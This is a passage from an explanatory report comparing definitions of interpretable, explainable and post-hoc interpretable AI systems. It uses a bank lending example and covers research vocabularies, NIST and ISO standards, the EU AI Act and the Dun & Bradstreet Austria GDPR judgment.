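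But Gilpin and colleagues use "interpretable" and "explainable" differently. They judge an explanation by its *interpretability* (how well people can understand its description of the system's internals) and its *completeness* (how accurately it describes the system's operation). An explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Explainability requires both qualities, along with the ability to answer relevant questions and withstand an audit. Explainable models are therefore, by definition, a subset of interpretable ones.

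The definitions also show why Gilpin and colleagues consider explainability difficult, since the most complete descriptions are hard to read and the most readable ones often don't predict much. They want researchers to judge an explanation method by how well it does along the whole range between these extremes. They also consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase the trust of people who cannot understand its limitations.

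When "explainable" means only that the system gives an understandable account, that account still has to be interpretable to its recipient, even if the model isn't.

### Two independent axes?

Ciatto and colleagues reject both implications and call interpretation and explanation "orthogonal", or independent of each other. Interpretation makes a model easier to understand by presenting the same model in a better way, while explanation does so by producing another model that imitates it. A plot of the network's decisions, for example, is interpretation only.

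Moves along the explanation axis are harder to separate from moves along the other axis. A tree fitted to the network is also drawn in a new way, so Ciatto and colleagues expect people to usually have to work on both axes. Their definition also connects the axes, since an explanation counts as clear only if it makes something more interpretable to somebody. The claim that the axes are "orthogonal" is convincing if it means that these are different activities, but not if it means that one can succeed without the other.

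It is also a claim about activities, so it doesn't show whether a system can have one property without the other. The lending examples show that neither property implies the other, as long as "interpretable" means that a reader can follow the mechanism and "explainable" means that the system gives an understandable account. The three-rule policy and the network can each run with or without letters to applicants, which gives all four combinations.

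### The four quadrants

Gambhir and colleagues also consider all four combinations, but conclude that, in general, models that are explainable but not interpretable "do not exist". The table compares their examples with the lending systems.

| Combination | Examples from Gambhir and colleagues | Lending system that fits the definitions used here |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable and explainable | Newtonian gravity, shallow decision trees | Three-rule policy that tells applicants the deciding rule |
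| Interpretable but not explainable | An image network's features that people can visualise but not relate to physics | Three-rule policy that prints only "refused" |
| Explainable but not interpretable | None | Network with a program that writes clear letters |
| Neither | Proprietary language models | Network that prints only "refused" |

The disagreement comes partly from their definition of explainability as a link between a model and existing knowledge of the subject. Under this definition, a physicist has to identify a component or behaviour of the model before asking whether it corresponds to anything in physics. Explanation therefore requires prior interpretation, so nothing can fall into the third row.

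Physics has clear examples of the second row. Cosmologists use simple formulas to describe how the density of a dark matter cloud changes with distance from its centre, and they often calibrate the formulas' free parameters to simulations. They know exactly how each parameter affects the result, but not why the formulas have the shape they do. By the same standard, the lending policy would be explainable if bankers knew why people with missed payments tend to default.

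Two apparent counterexamples show how little interpretation Gambhir and colleagues require. One is a prediction in particle physics that involves a long series of nearly impossible integrals. Nobody can follow the entire calculation, but physicists can recognise how the result depends on the strength of the force and relate that to the theory. The other is a neural network that imitates a slower physical simulation. Its workings are opaque, but researchers can test how it responds to noise and behaves in extreme cases. Gambhir and colleagues count this as partial interpretation, whereas in this report it would be a post-hoc analysis of an opaque model.

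Because even testing a model from the outside counts, the empty quadrant means only that people must learn something about a model before they can connect it with what they already know. This is hard to deny, and it is consistent with a network that nobody can follow but whose software writes clear letters.

The quadrants also suggest sharper boundaries than the examples support. Gambhir and colleagues mention AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, in their discussion of the "neither" group. Yet they explain that its design relies on the biochemical fact that parts of a protein that are close together in space have related histories of mutation. They add that noticing this required some interpretation of AlphaFold's structure. By their own definitions, then, AlphaFold is partly interpretable and partly explainable. They do say that the two axes are correlated. Still, a scale for each property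 would fit AlphaFold better than four boxes.

Their claim does include a useful warning about evidence. A letter based on rerunning the network and one with an invented reason may be equally clear to the applicant, but only the first gives the bank grounds for believing it. A system can therefore give an understandable account even if nobody has interpreted the model, but nobody should trust that account until someone has examined the model or tested its behaviour.

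### Roles for acts instead of labels for systems

In Zhong's view, the definitions of interpretability and explainability assign roles to acts, "not disjoint labels to AI systems", so one system can be both interpreted and explained.

Zhong applies this idea by sorting the operations that lead to an explanation.

| Role | What belongs there | Example from the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Data interpretation | Establishing what features mean and which changes are possible | An applicant cannot undo missed payments |
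| Model interpretation | Directly reading a mechanism the predictor uses | Reading the first rule of the policy |
| Output interpretation | Recording what the model produces | The network gives a score of 0.3 |
| Post-hoc analysis | Fitting a surrogate, computing attributions or searching for a counterfactual | Fitting a one-rule tree to the network |
| Aggregation | Selecting, ordering and wording the findings | Writing the letter |

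The distinction between model interpretation and post-hoc analysis depends on where a finding comes from. "Refuse anyone with missed payments" is both the first rule of the policy and the rule of the tree that imitates the network. Reading it in the policy is model interpretation, and the rule holds for every applicant. Getting it from the tree is post-hoc analysis, and the network decides differently in some cases. Someone who sees only the rule can't tell whether it always holds, so the bank should say where it came from.

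One method can involve several roles. To find a counterfactual for a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, an analyst might read the trees' leaves, search the regions they define and check each candidate with the forest. Zhong counts reading the leaves as model interpretation, searching the regions as post-hoc analysis and checking the candidates as output interpretation. Using a model's internals to speed up an attribution doesn't turn the attribution into model interpretation.

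Post-hoc analysis can also come before model interpretation. Zhong discusses CBM-zero, a method that maps a trained model's internals to named concepts. Constructing this mapping is post-hoc analysis, because the original model didn't use it to make predictions. The converted model predicts from the concepts, and examining how it uses them is model interpretation. An analyst therefore has to state which of the two models a finding describes.

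This scheme handles mixed cases better than three labels do, but it has its own borderline cases. Zhong classes as model interpretation the reading of a circuit that the predictor uses. However, researchers who trace circuits in language models often train a replacement for parts of the model first, which is fitting a surrogate under Zhong's rule. Whether they are then reading the original model's mechanism depends on how well the replacement matches it, and that can't be determined from the rule alone. The scheme also needs more testing, because Zhong alone classified the three methods in its main comparison and there is no evidence yet that other people would classify them the same way.

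People who buy and regulate AI will still need names for entire systems, because a vendor sells the bank a product rather than a list of operations. The three class names can serve this purpose if people also specify the audience, as the roles do, by calling a system interpretable *to loan officers* or explainable *to applicants who ask why they were refused*.

### A model together with a tool

Anyone who can run a trained model can analyse it afterwards, even if it is fully readable. The analyst can compute Shapley attributions for the three-rule policy as easily as for a small network. If "post-hoc interpretable" described only the model, the bank would therefore learn very little from the label, because it would apply to almost every model. The exceptions would be models that people can't access, which Gambhir and colleagues regard as impossible to interpret however simple they are.

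The term is more informative when it describes a model together with a tool. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues note that post-hoc methods usually place some conditions on the model, such as being differentiable, so that one can calculate how quickly the output changes with each input. The bank's network may meet this condition, but a decision tree's output stays constant within a leaf and then jumps, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and is of no use to the analyst. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues suspect that a method that works on only one specific model is really part of that model's design.

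Even a suitable tool can produce a useless result. Zhong warns that attributions to engineered features can be mathematically sound but unintelligible to users. If the network's inputs include a vendor's unexplained index, the applicant cannot act on an attribution of −0.2 to that index. The vendor who advertises a post-hoc interpretable network should therefore name the tool, the question it answers and the people who can use the answer.

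Running a tool on a readable model can be worthwhile too. Leblanc argues that readable models and explanation methods make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The tool can reveal things that are hard to see by reading, and the readable model lets people check the tool. He cites a finding by Christoph Molnar that TreeSHAP, a fast way to calculate attributions for tree-based models, can give a non-zero number to a feature that doesn't influence the prediction. If TreeSHAP did this to income in the three-rule policy, a loan officer could see at once that no rule mentions income. Leblanc also cites evidence that different measures of feature importance disagree less when a model uses fewer features.

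Reading a model's mechanism can also show what an attribution leaves unclear. When the reference is an average earner with no missed payments, the refused applicant's high income gets an attribution of +0.05 in both the bank's network and its closest additive model, but it helped the applicant only in the additive model. Anyone can see that it helped there by reading the formula, but an analyst of the network would have to run another comparison to find out that it didn't help.

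### Why surrogates need readable models

Post-hoc analysis also depends on interpretable models in a more basic way, because a surrogate meant to help people understand a model they can't read must itself be readable. Ciatto and colleagues observe that these methods mostly rest on the unstated assumption that the models they produce have a form people find easy to understand.

Some methods build a surrogate M′ using only a set of inputs and the outputs that the original model M gives for them. Ciatto and colleagues point out that these methods have to solve the same problem as someone who designs a readable model from scratch. In the earlier notation, the analyst has to

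minimise disagreement(M′, M), subject to I_A(R′) ≥ 1 − ε,

where R′ is the surrogate's representation and A is its reader. The designer of a readable lending model would minimise its errors about who repays. The analyst minimises disagreement with the network instead, but the restriction on readability is the same.

The two goals often conflict. Suppose the analyst fits larger and larger trees to the bank's network and compares their decisions on 1,000 applications.

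| Leaves in the surrogate | Disagreements with the network | Can the auditor follow the whole tree? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | Yes |
| 40 | 30 | With some effort |
| 10,000 | 5 | No |

The numbers in this example are invented, but the problem occurs in practice. Gilpin and colleagues describe DeepRED, which converts deep neural networks into decision trees. Its trees can closely match the original network, but they can be quite large, and the method needs a lot of time and memory. The bank's largest tree would leave the auditor with two models to understand instead of one. A tree for a small group of similar applications may be both short and accurate, so local surrogates are often more practical.

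Gambhir and colleagues note that physicists also train small models to imitate large ones because the small ones run faster, for instance at the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors produce data very quickly. Such a model can work well even if it is opaque. It becomes a tool for understanding only when researchers choose a form they can read, such as a short formula. Gambhir and colleagues say that the imitation's structure is then itself the interpretation.

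Other post-hoc methods depend less on readable models. A counterfactual search doesn't need a second model, but the applicant still has to understand the features it changes.

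## Other uses of the words in research, standards and law

A bank's network with a tool for computing attributions is a post-hoc interpretable system, but other writers label it differently. Rudin would call it explainable and Lipton interpretable, while Miller treats the two words as synonyms. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that such a network is explainable even without the tool. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski (2021) reserves "explanation" for an account of the mechanism, which attributions hardly provide.

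| Vocabulary | Meaning of "interpretable" | Meaning of "explainable" |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Roughly an interpretable system | An opaque model with a second model that explains it, which is one kind of post-hoc interpretable system |
| Lipton | An interpretable system or a post-hoc interpretable one | No separate class, since post-hoc explanation is a kind of interpretability |
| Miller and others who use synonyms | Any of the three classes | Any of the three classes |
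| Erasmus and colleagues | A system whose explanation someone can turn into a more understandable one | Any system whose output follows from known facts about it, even if it is opaque |
| Broniatowski | A system whose output users can relate to their own decision (no exact equivalent) | A system with a detailed account of its mechanism, usually an interpretable system |

### Rudin, Lipton and the synonym users

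Rudin's definition of an interpretable model, which Broniatowski quotes, is looser than her reputation suggests. A model qualifies if its designer has restricted it so that someone finds it useful or so that it respects "structural knowledge of the domain". The three-rule lending policy meets this definition. So does a huge network designed so that a higher income never lowers the score, because that restriction reflects knowledge about lending, even though nobody could follow how the network computes a score. Rudin's advice is mostly about models that people can read, so "interpretable system" is usually the right translation of her term, but a vendor could cite her definition to justify delivering the huge network.

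Her definition of "explainable" is narrow because it requires a second model. The one-rule tree that imitates the bank's network meets this definition, but strictly speaking, the analyst's comparison of two scores does not.

Lipton divides interpretability by two questions: how does the model work, and what else can it tell me? The second covers post-hoc explanations, including explanations in words and explanations by example, such as telling a doctor that the model classified a tumour as malignant because it resembles certain other tumours. Lipton describes work by Krening and colleagues in which one model chooses actions and another, trained on human players' explanations, puts the first model's state into words. A system that gives users such sentences could be an explainable system, but in Lipton's vocabulary it is post-hoc interpretable. Since the training rewards sentences that resemble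 what people said, the sentences may sound right without being faithful to the first model.

When a text uses "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, the word alone doesn't show which kind of system it means. Broniatowski finds this usage common in computer science and quotes a definition that shows how easily it arises, in which Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it, in terms a human can understand. The best way to interpret such a text is to check what its system provides: rules that people can read, an analysis that researchers run afterwards, or an account that the software sends with each output.

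### Networks that are already explainable

Erasmus and colleagues think that explanations of neural networks already exist but people don't understand them. They use *interpretation* to mean turning an explanation into a more understandable one, so explanation comes before interpretation. Most researchers instead begin with a network that nobody can explain and look for a way to explain it.

Their argument starts from the philosophy of science, where an explanation has three parts: the thing to explain, the facts that explain it, and a process connecting the two. They apply four established accounts of that process to neural networks.

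| Account | How it explains | Application to the bank's network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | The result follows logically from facts and at least one law | The parameters, the application and the threshold together entail the refusal |
| Inductive-statistical | Facts and statistical laws make the result probable | The training procedure and the old cases make accurate scores likely |
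| Causal-mechanical | Causal processes and their interactions lead to the result | Signals pass from unit to unit and combine into a score |
| New mechanist | Parts and their activities bring about the result, without gaps | Units and layers each do their work, from the application to the score |

The next step is that making an explanation more complex does not stop it from being one, which they call the *indefeasibility* of explanation. Suppose a steel ball rolls across a table because someone has brought a magnet close to it. The movement follows from the magnet's position and the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals. Adding the distance, the friction and the laws of motion would make the explanation harder to understand, but the movement would still follow from it. In general, if a result x follows from a law L and observations E, it also follows from E and any set of laws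 L₁, …, Lₙ that together entail L.

Erasmus and colleagues accept that this allows some bad explanations. In an old philosophical example, someone explains why salt dissolved by saying that all salt dissolves and that this salt was hexed. The hex claim makes the explanation worse, but it is still an explanation. It would fail to be one only if it included a claim inconsistent with the evidence, such as that only hexed salt dissolves.

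The next example is a real network, which researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to sort mammograms into four categories of breast density. In clinical use, it agreed with expert assessments 90 percent of the time. A deductive explanation of one classification would list every weight in the network's 18 layers, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the image goes into the most probable category. The bank could likewise list its model's 12,301 parameters, the applicant's twenty features and the threshold of 0.5, from which the score of 0.3 and the refusal follow by arithmetic.

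Understanding is different because it depends partly on the person. Philosophers disagree about what it requires besides an explanation. Strevens holds that a person must grasp the explanation, and that grasping is a psychological state. De Regt holds that understanding rests on a theory whose characteristic consequences a scientist can recognise without exact calculation. Nobody gains either kind of understanding from 12,301 numbers. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is actually between accuracy and understandability.

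Interpretation is their remedy, and they classify it in three ways:

- It is *partial* if it still explains the same result, for example by a shorter deduction, and *total* if every part of the explanation changes. Replacing an unexplained variable v with "radiologically white tissue" throughout is total.
- It is *local* if it explains only some of what the original explained. Take a network that has learned to output the absolute value |x|. For positive inputs, the simpler function f(x) = x explains the same outputs exactly.
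- It is *approximative* if the new explanation uses a function g(x) whose outputs are close to those of the network, f(x), and *isomorphic* if it keeps the original's structure in a more familiar form.

In these terms, the analyst's one-rule tree for similar applications is a local, approximative interpretation of the printout. Ciatto and colleagues would call fitting that tree an explanation, and reserve "interpretation" for showing the same network in a better way. A reader who applies one paper's definitions to the other will misread this example.

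The account is useful because it makes people ask how the new explanation relates to the old one. If both the facts and the result have changed, understanding the second explanation may teach nothing about the first. Erasmus and colleagues therefore want justification for the substitution, such as evidence that one explanation approximates the other. The analyst's count of two disagreements in 100 similar cases is evidence of that kind.

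#### The pragmatist objection

Philosophers with a *pragmatic* view of explanation, such as van Fraassen and Achinstein, think that traditional accounts leave out the audience and its context. On this view, a deduction from 12,301 parameters may be sound and still explain nothing to the applicant. A network would not be explainable until someone produced an account that the audience could use.

Erasmus and colleagues make three replies. First, people can choose whichever of the four accounts suits their purpose, so context matters even if it isn't part of the definition. Second, pragmatists accept the same three-part structure and only add to it, so they could adopt a version of this theory of interpretation. Third, explanation and understanding should be kept separate, because nobody can understand something without an explanation of it, but people often have explanations they don't yet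 understand, especially while they are learning.

The third reply is the best, because the first two show only that the theories can coexist. A student who copies out a correct proof has a proof, even without understanding it. But if the printout of a network's parameters counts as an explanation, then every network with accessible parameters is explainable, and people can no longer use the word "explainable" to choose between networks.

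Erasmus and colleagues make much the same complaint about a rival theory, which treats explanations as physical parts of the world instead of descriptions. They object that it would make every existing network explainable automatically, which has little to do with what people want when they call for explainable AI. But those people don't want the printout that counts as an explanation under Erasmus and colleagues' own theory either. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that these people should ask for interpretations instead. That reply is consistent, but it makes their theory a poor guide to texts whose writers use "explainable" for something a recipient can understand.

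### NIST and ISO

Broniatowski distinguishes interpretation from explanation differently, drawing on research into how people remember and use information. People form a detailed representation of what they see and, in parallel, a simple *gist* of what it means to them. An interpretation is a gist that relates a system's output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. An explanation describes the process that produced the output, usually in technical detail.

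In his example, a car's "check engine" light comes on. The explanation is that the car's software has detected an irregular flow of fuel. The interpretation for the driver is that the car needs a mechanic. He expects explanations to suit technical specialists who need to find faults, and interpretations to suit people who need to make a decision.

This almost reverses Rudin's usage. Rudin calls the three-rule policy interpretable because its form is readable, but in Broniatowski's terms a loan officer who traces a refusal through the rules has an explanation. The officer has an interpretation when they see that the applicant is too great a risk for the bank. The statement in the applicant's letter, "You would have got the loan without the missed payments", fits neither term well. It is as simple as a gist and helps the applicant decide what to do, but it is also a claim about how the decision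 was made.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance published in 2023, makes nearly the same distinction. In the framework, explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means in the context of the system's purpose.

ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, a technical specification from the international standards body ISO, covers both explainability and interpretability in machine-learning models and AI systems. ISO's general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989:2022, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. This definition is close to that of an explainable system and doesn't require anyone to follow the mechanism. A program that gives applicants the reason "missed payments" could therefore meet the ISO definition but fall well short of an explanation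 in the NIST sense.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies both words to outputs and decisions, not to mechanisms. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, suppliers must make high-risk systems transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system, such as the bank. Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

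The supplier must also provide instructions that the deployer can understand. Where applicable, these must describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output". The words "where applicable" suggest that a system without this ability could still comply if the deployer can interpret the output in some other way. Article 13 doesn't ban opaque networks from lending, though it might seem to if read with Rudin's definitions. Its requirement is much closer to NIST's sense of "interpret".

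Article 86 gives a person like the applicant the right to an explanation from the deployer, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies if a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover both the main elements of the decision and "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". A letter that explains only the network's assessment of the application might not be enough. The bank should also say whether an employee reviewed the score, and would be wise to mention the threshold.

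#### Which duties apply in December 2026

Article 13 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date need not meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly. A supplier that sells its lending network before December 2027 may be able to keep selling the same design without complying with Article 13.

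Suppliers also have little official guidance on how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard had appeared by then, on quality management. Systems that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. ISO/IEC TS 6254 may be useful to a supplier, but following it doesn't create that presumption.

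The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions listed in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the amended text. The law firm Steptoe also notes that the Omnibus leaves the dates of duties it doesn't address unchanged. Applicants therefore appear to have had this right since August. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no lending system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too. The applicant seems to have the better argument, though a court may have to decide.

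Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. For automated decisions, it often does.

#### The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The court held that the explanation given to a person must enable them to understand and challenge the decision.

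The blog datenschutz-notizen quotes the central requirement that the organisation explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. The organisation need not hand over the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that an organisation that thinks the information includes a trade secret must submit that information to an authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

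The court also considered that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The analyst's comparison of the scores with and without the missed payments does this for the refused applicant. The printout of 12,301 parameters may count as an explanation under Erasmus and colleagues' account, but it would not satisfy the court because it doesn't enable the applicant to challenge the decision.

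The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful. A language model given only the application and the refusal can supply a plausible reason, but it has no access to the procedure that the bank applied. A surrogate is safer if the bank reruns the network to check what the surrogate implies for this applicant. In American lending law, Regulation B, which Broniatowski quotes, similarly requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal and accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored".

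Any of the three classes could help a bank meet these duties, but only under certain conditions.

| Duty | Interpretable system | Post-hoc interpretable system | Explainable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13: the deployer can interpret the output | Enough if bank staff can follow the rules | Enough if the instructions tell staff how to read the analysis | Enough if bank staff understand the account and it is accurate |
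| Article 86: the affected person gets an explanation | Not enough without a letter to the applicant | Not enough until someone turns the findings into a letter | Enough if the letter also covers the system's role in the decision |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: the person can understand and challenge the decision | Not enough without a plain account of the rules the bank applied | Not enough without a plain account that the bank has checked against the network | Enough only if the account matches what the network did |

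The explainable system comes closest to satisfying the last two duties by itself, but its account can also most easily be false. A bank with a readable model has to write the letter itself, but its staff can check all of it against the rules.

### A supplier's "explainable" network

Suppose a supplier sells a second bank the same lending network and advertises it as explainable, because the software shows Shapley attributions for every decision. The bank's compliance officer knows the NIST definitions and takes "explainable" to mean that the bank can see how the network works.

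The officer opens the file of the refused applicant, a high earner with missed payments. The software compares the applicant with an average earner with a clean record, who scores 0.6, and shows +0.05 for income and −0.35 for missed payments. The officer concludes that the network starts at 0.6 and adds these two amounts.

| Income | Missed payments | Officer's formula | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
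| Average | None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| High | None | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Average | Some | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| High | Some | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The formula gives the right score for the refused applicant and, at a threshold of 0.5, the right decision for all four kinds of applicant. The officer could use it for months without noticing anything wrong, and could meanwhile assure an auditor that a high income never counts against anyone.

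The bank then lowers the threshold to 0.35 to lend a little more. According to the formula, it will still refuse everyone with missed payments, but the network now accepts average earners with missed payments, who score 0.40, and still refuses high earners with the same record. The bank has started lending to a group it meant to exclude, and it can't explain to the high earners why people with lower incomes are getting loans.

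The officer could have found the mistake by checking one more file. For an average earner with missed payments, the attribution for missed payments is −0.20 with the same reference. If the network subtracted a fixed amount for missed payments, the attribution would have been −0.35 in both files.

The supplier and the officer each use "explainable" in a sense that others also use. The supplier can point to writers who call a system explainable when someone can analyse it afterwards, and the officer can point to NIST. The contract should therefore describe the product without using the word. For example, it could say that the supplier provides a trained network and a tool that computes Shapley attributions, relative to a stated reference, for the bank's analysts, and that nobody can follow how the network computes its scores.

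With that description, the officer would also have known that the bank still had to rerun the network on the changed application and put the result in a letter, because an applicant who receives "missed payments: −0.35" can hardly challenge the decision.
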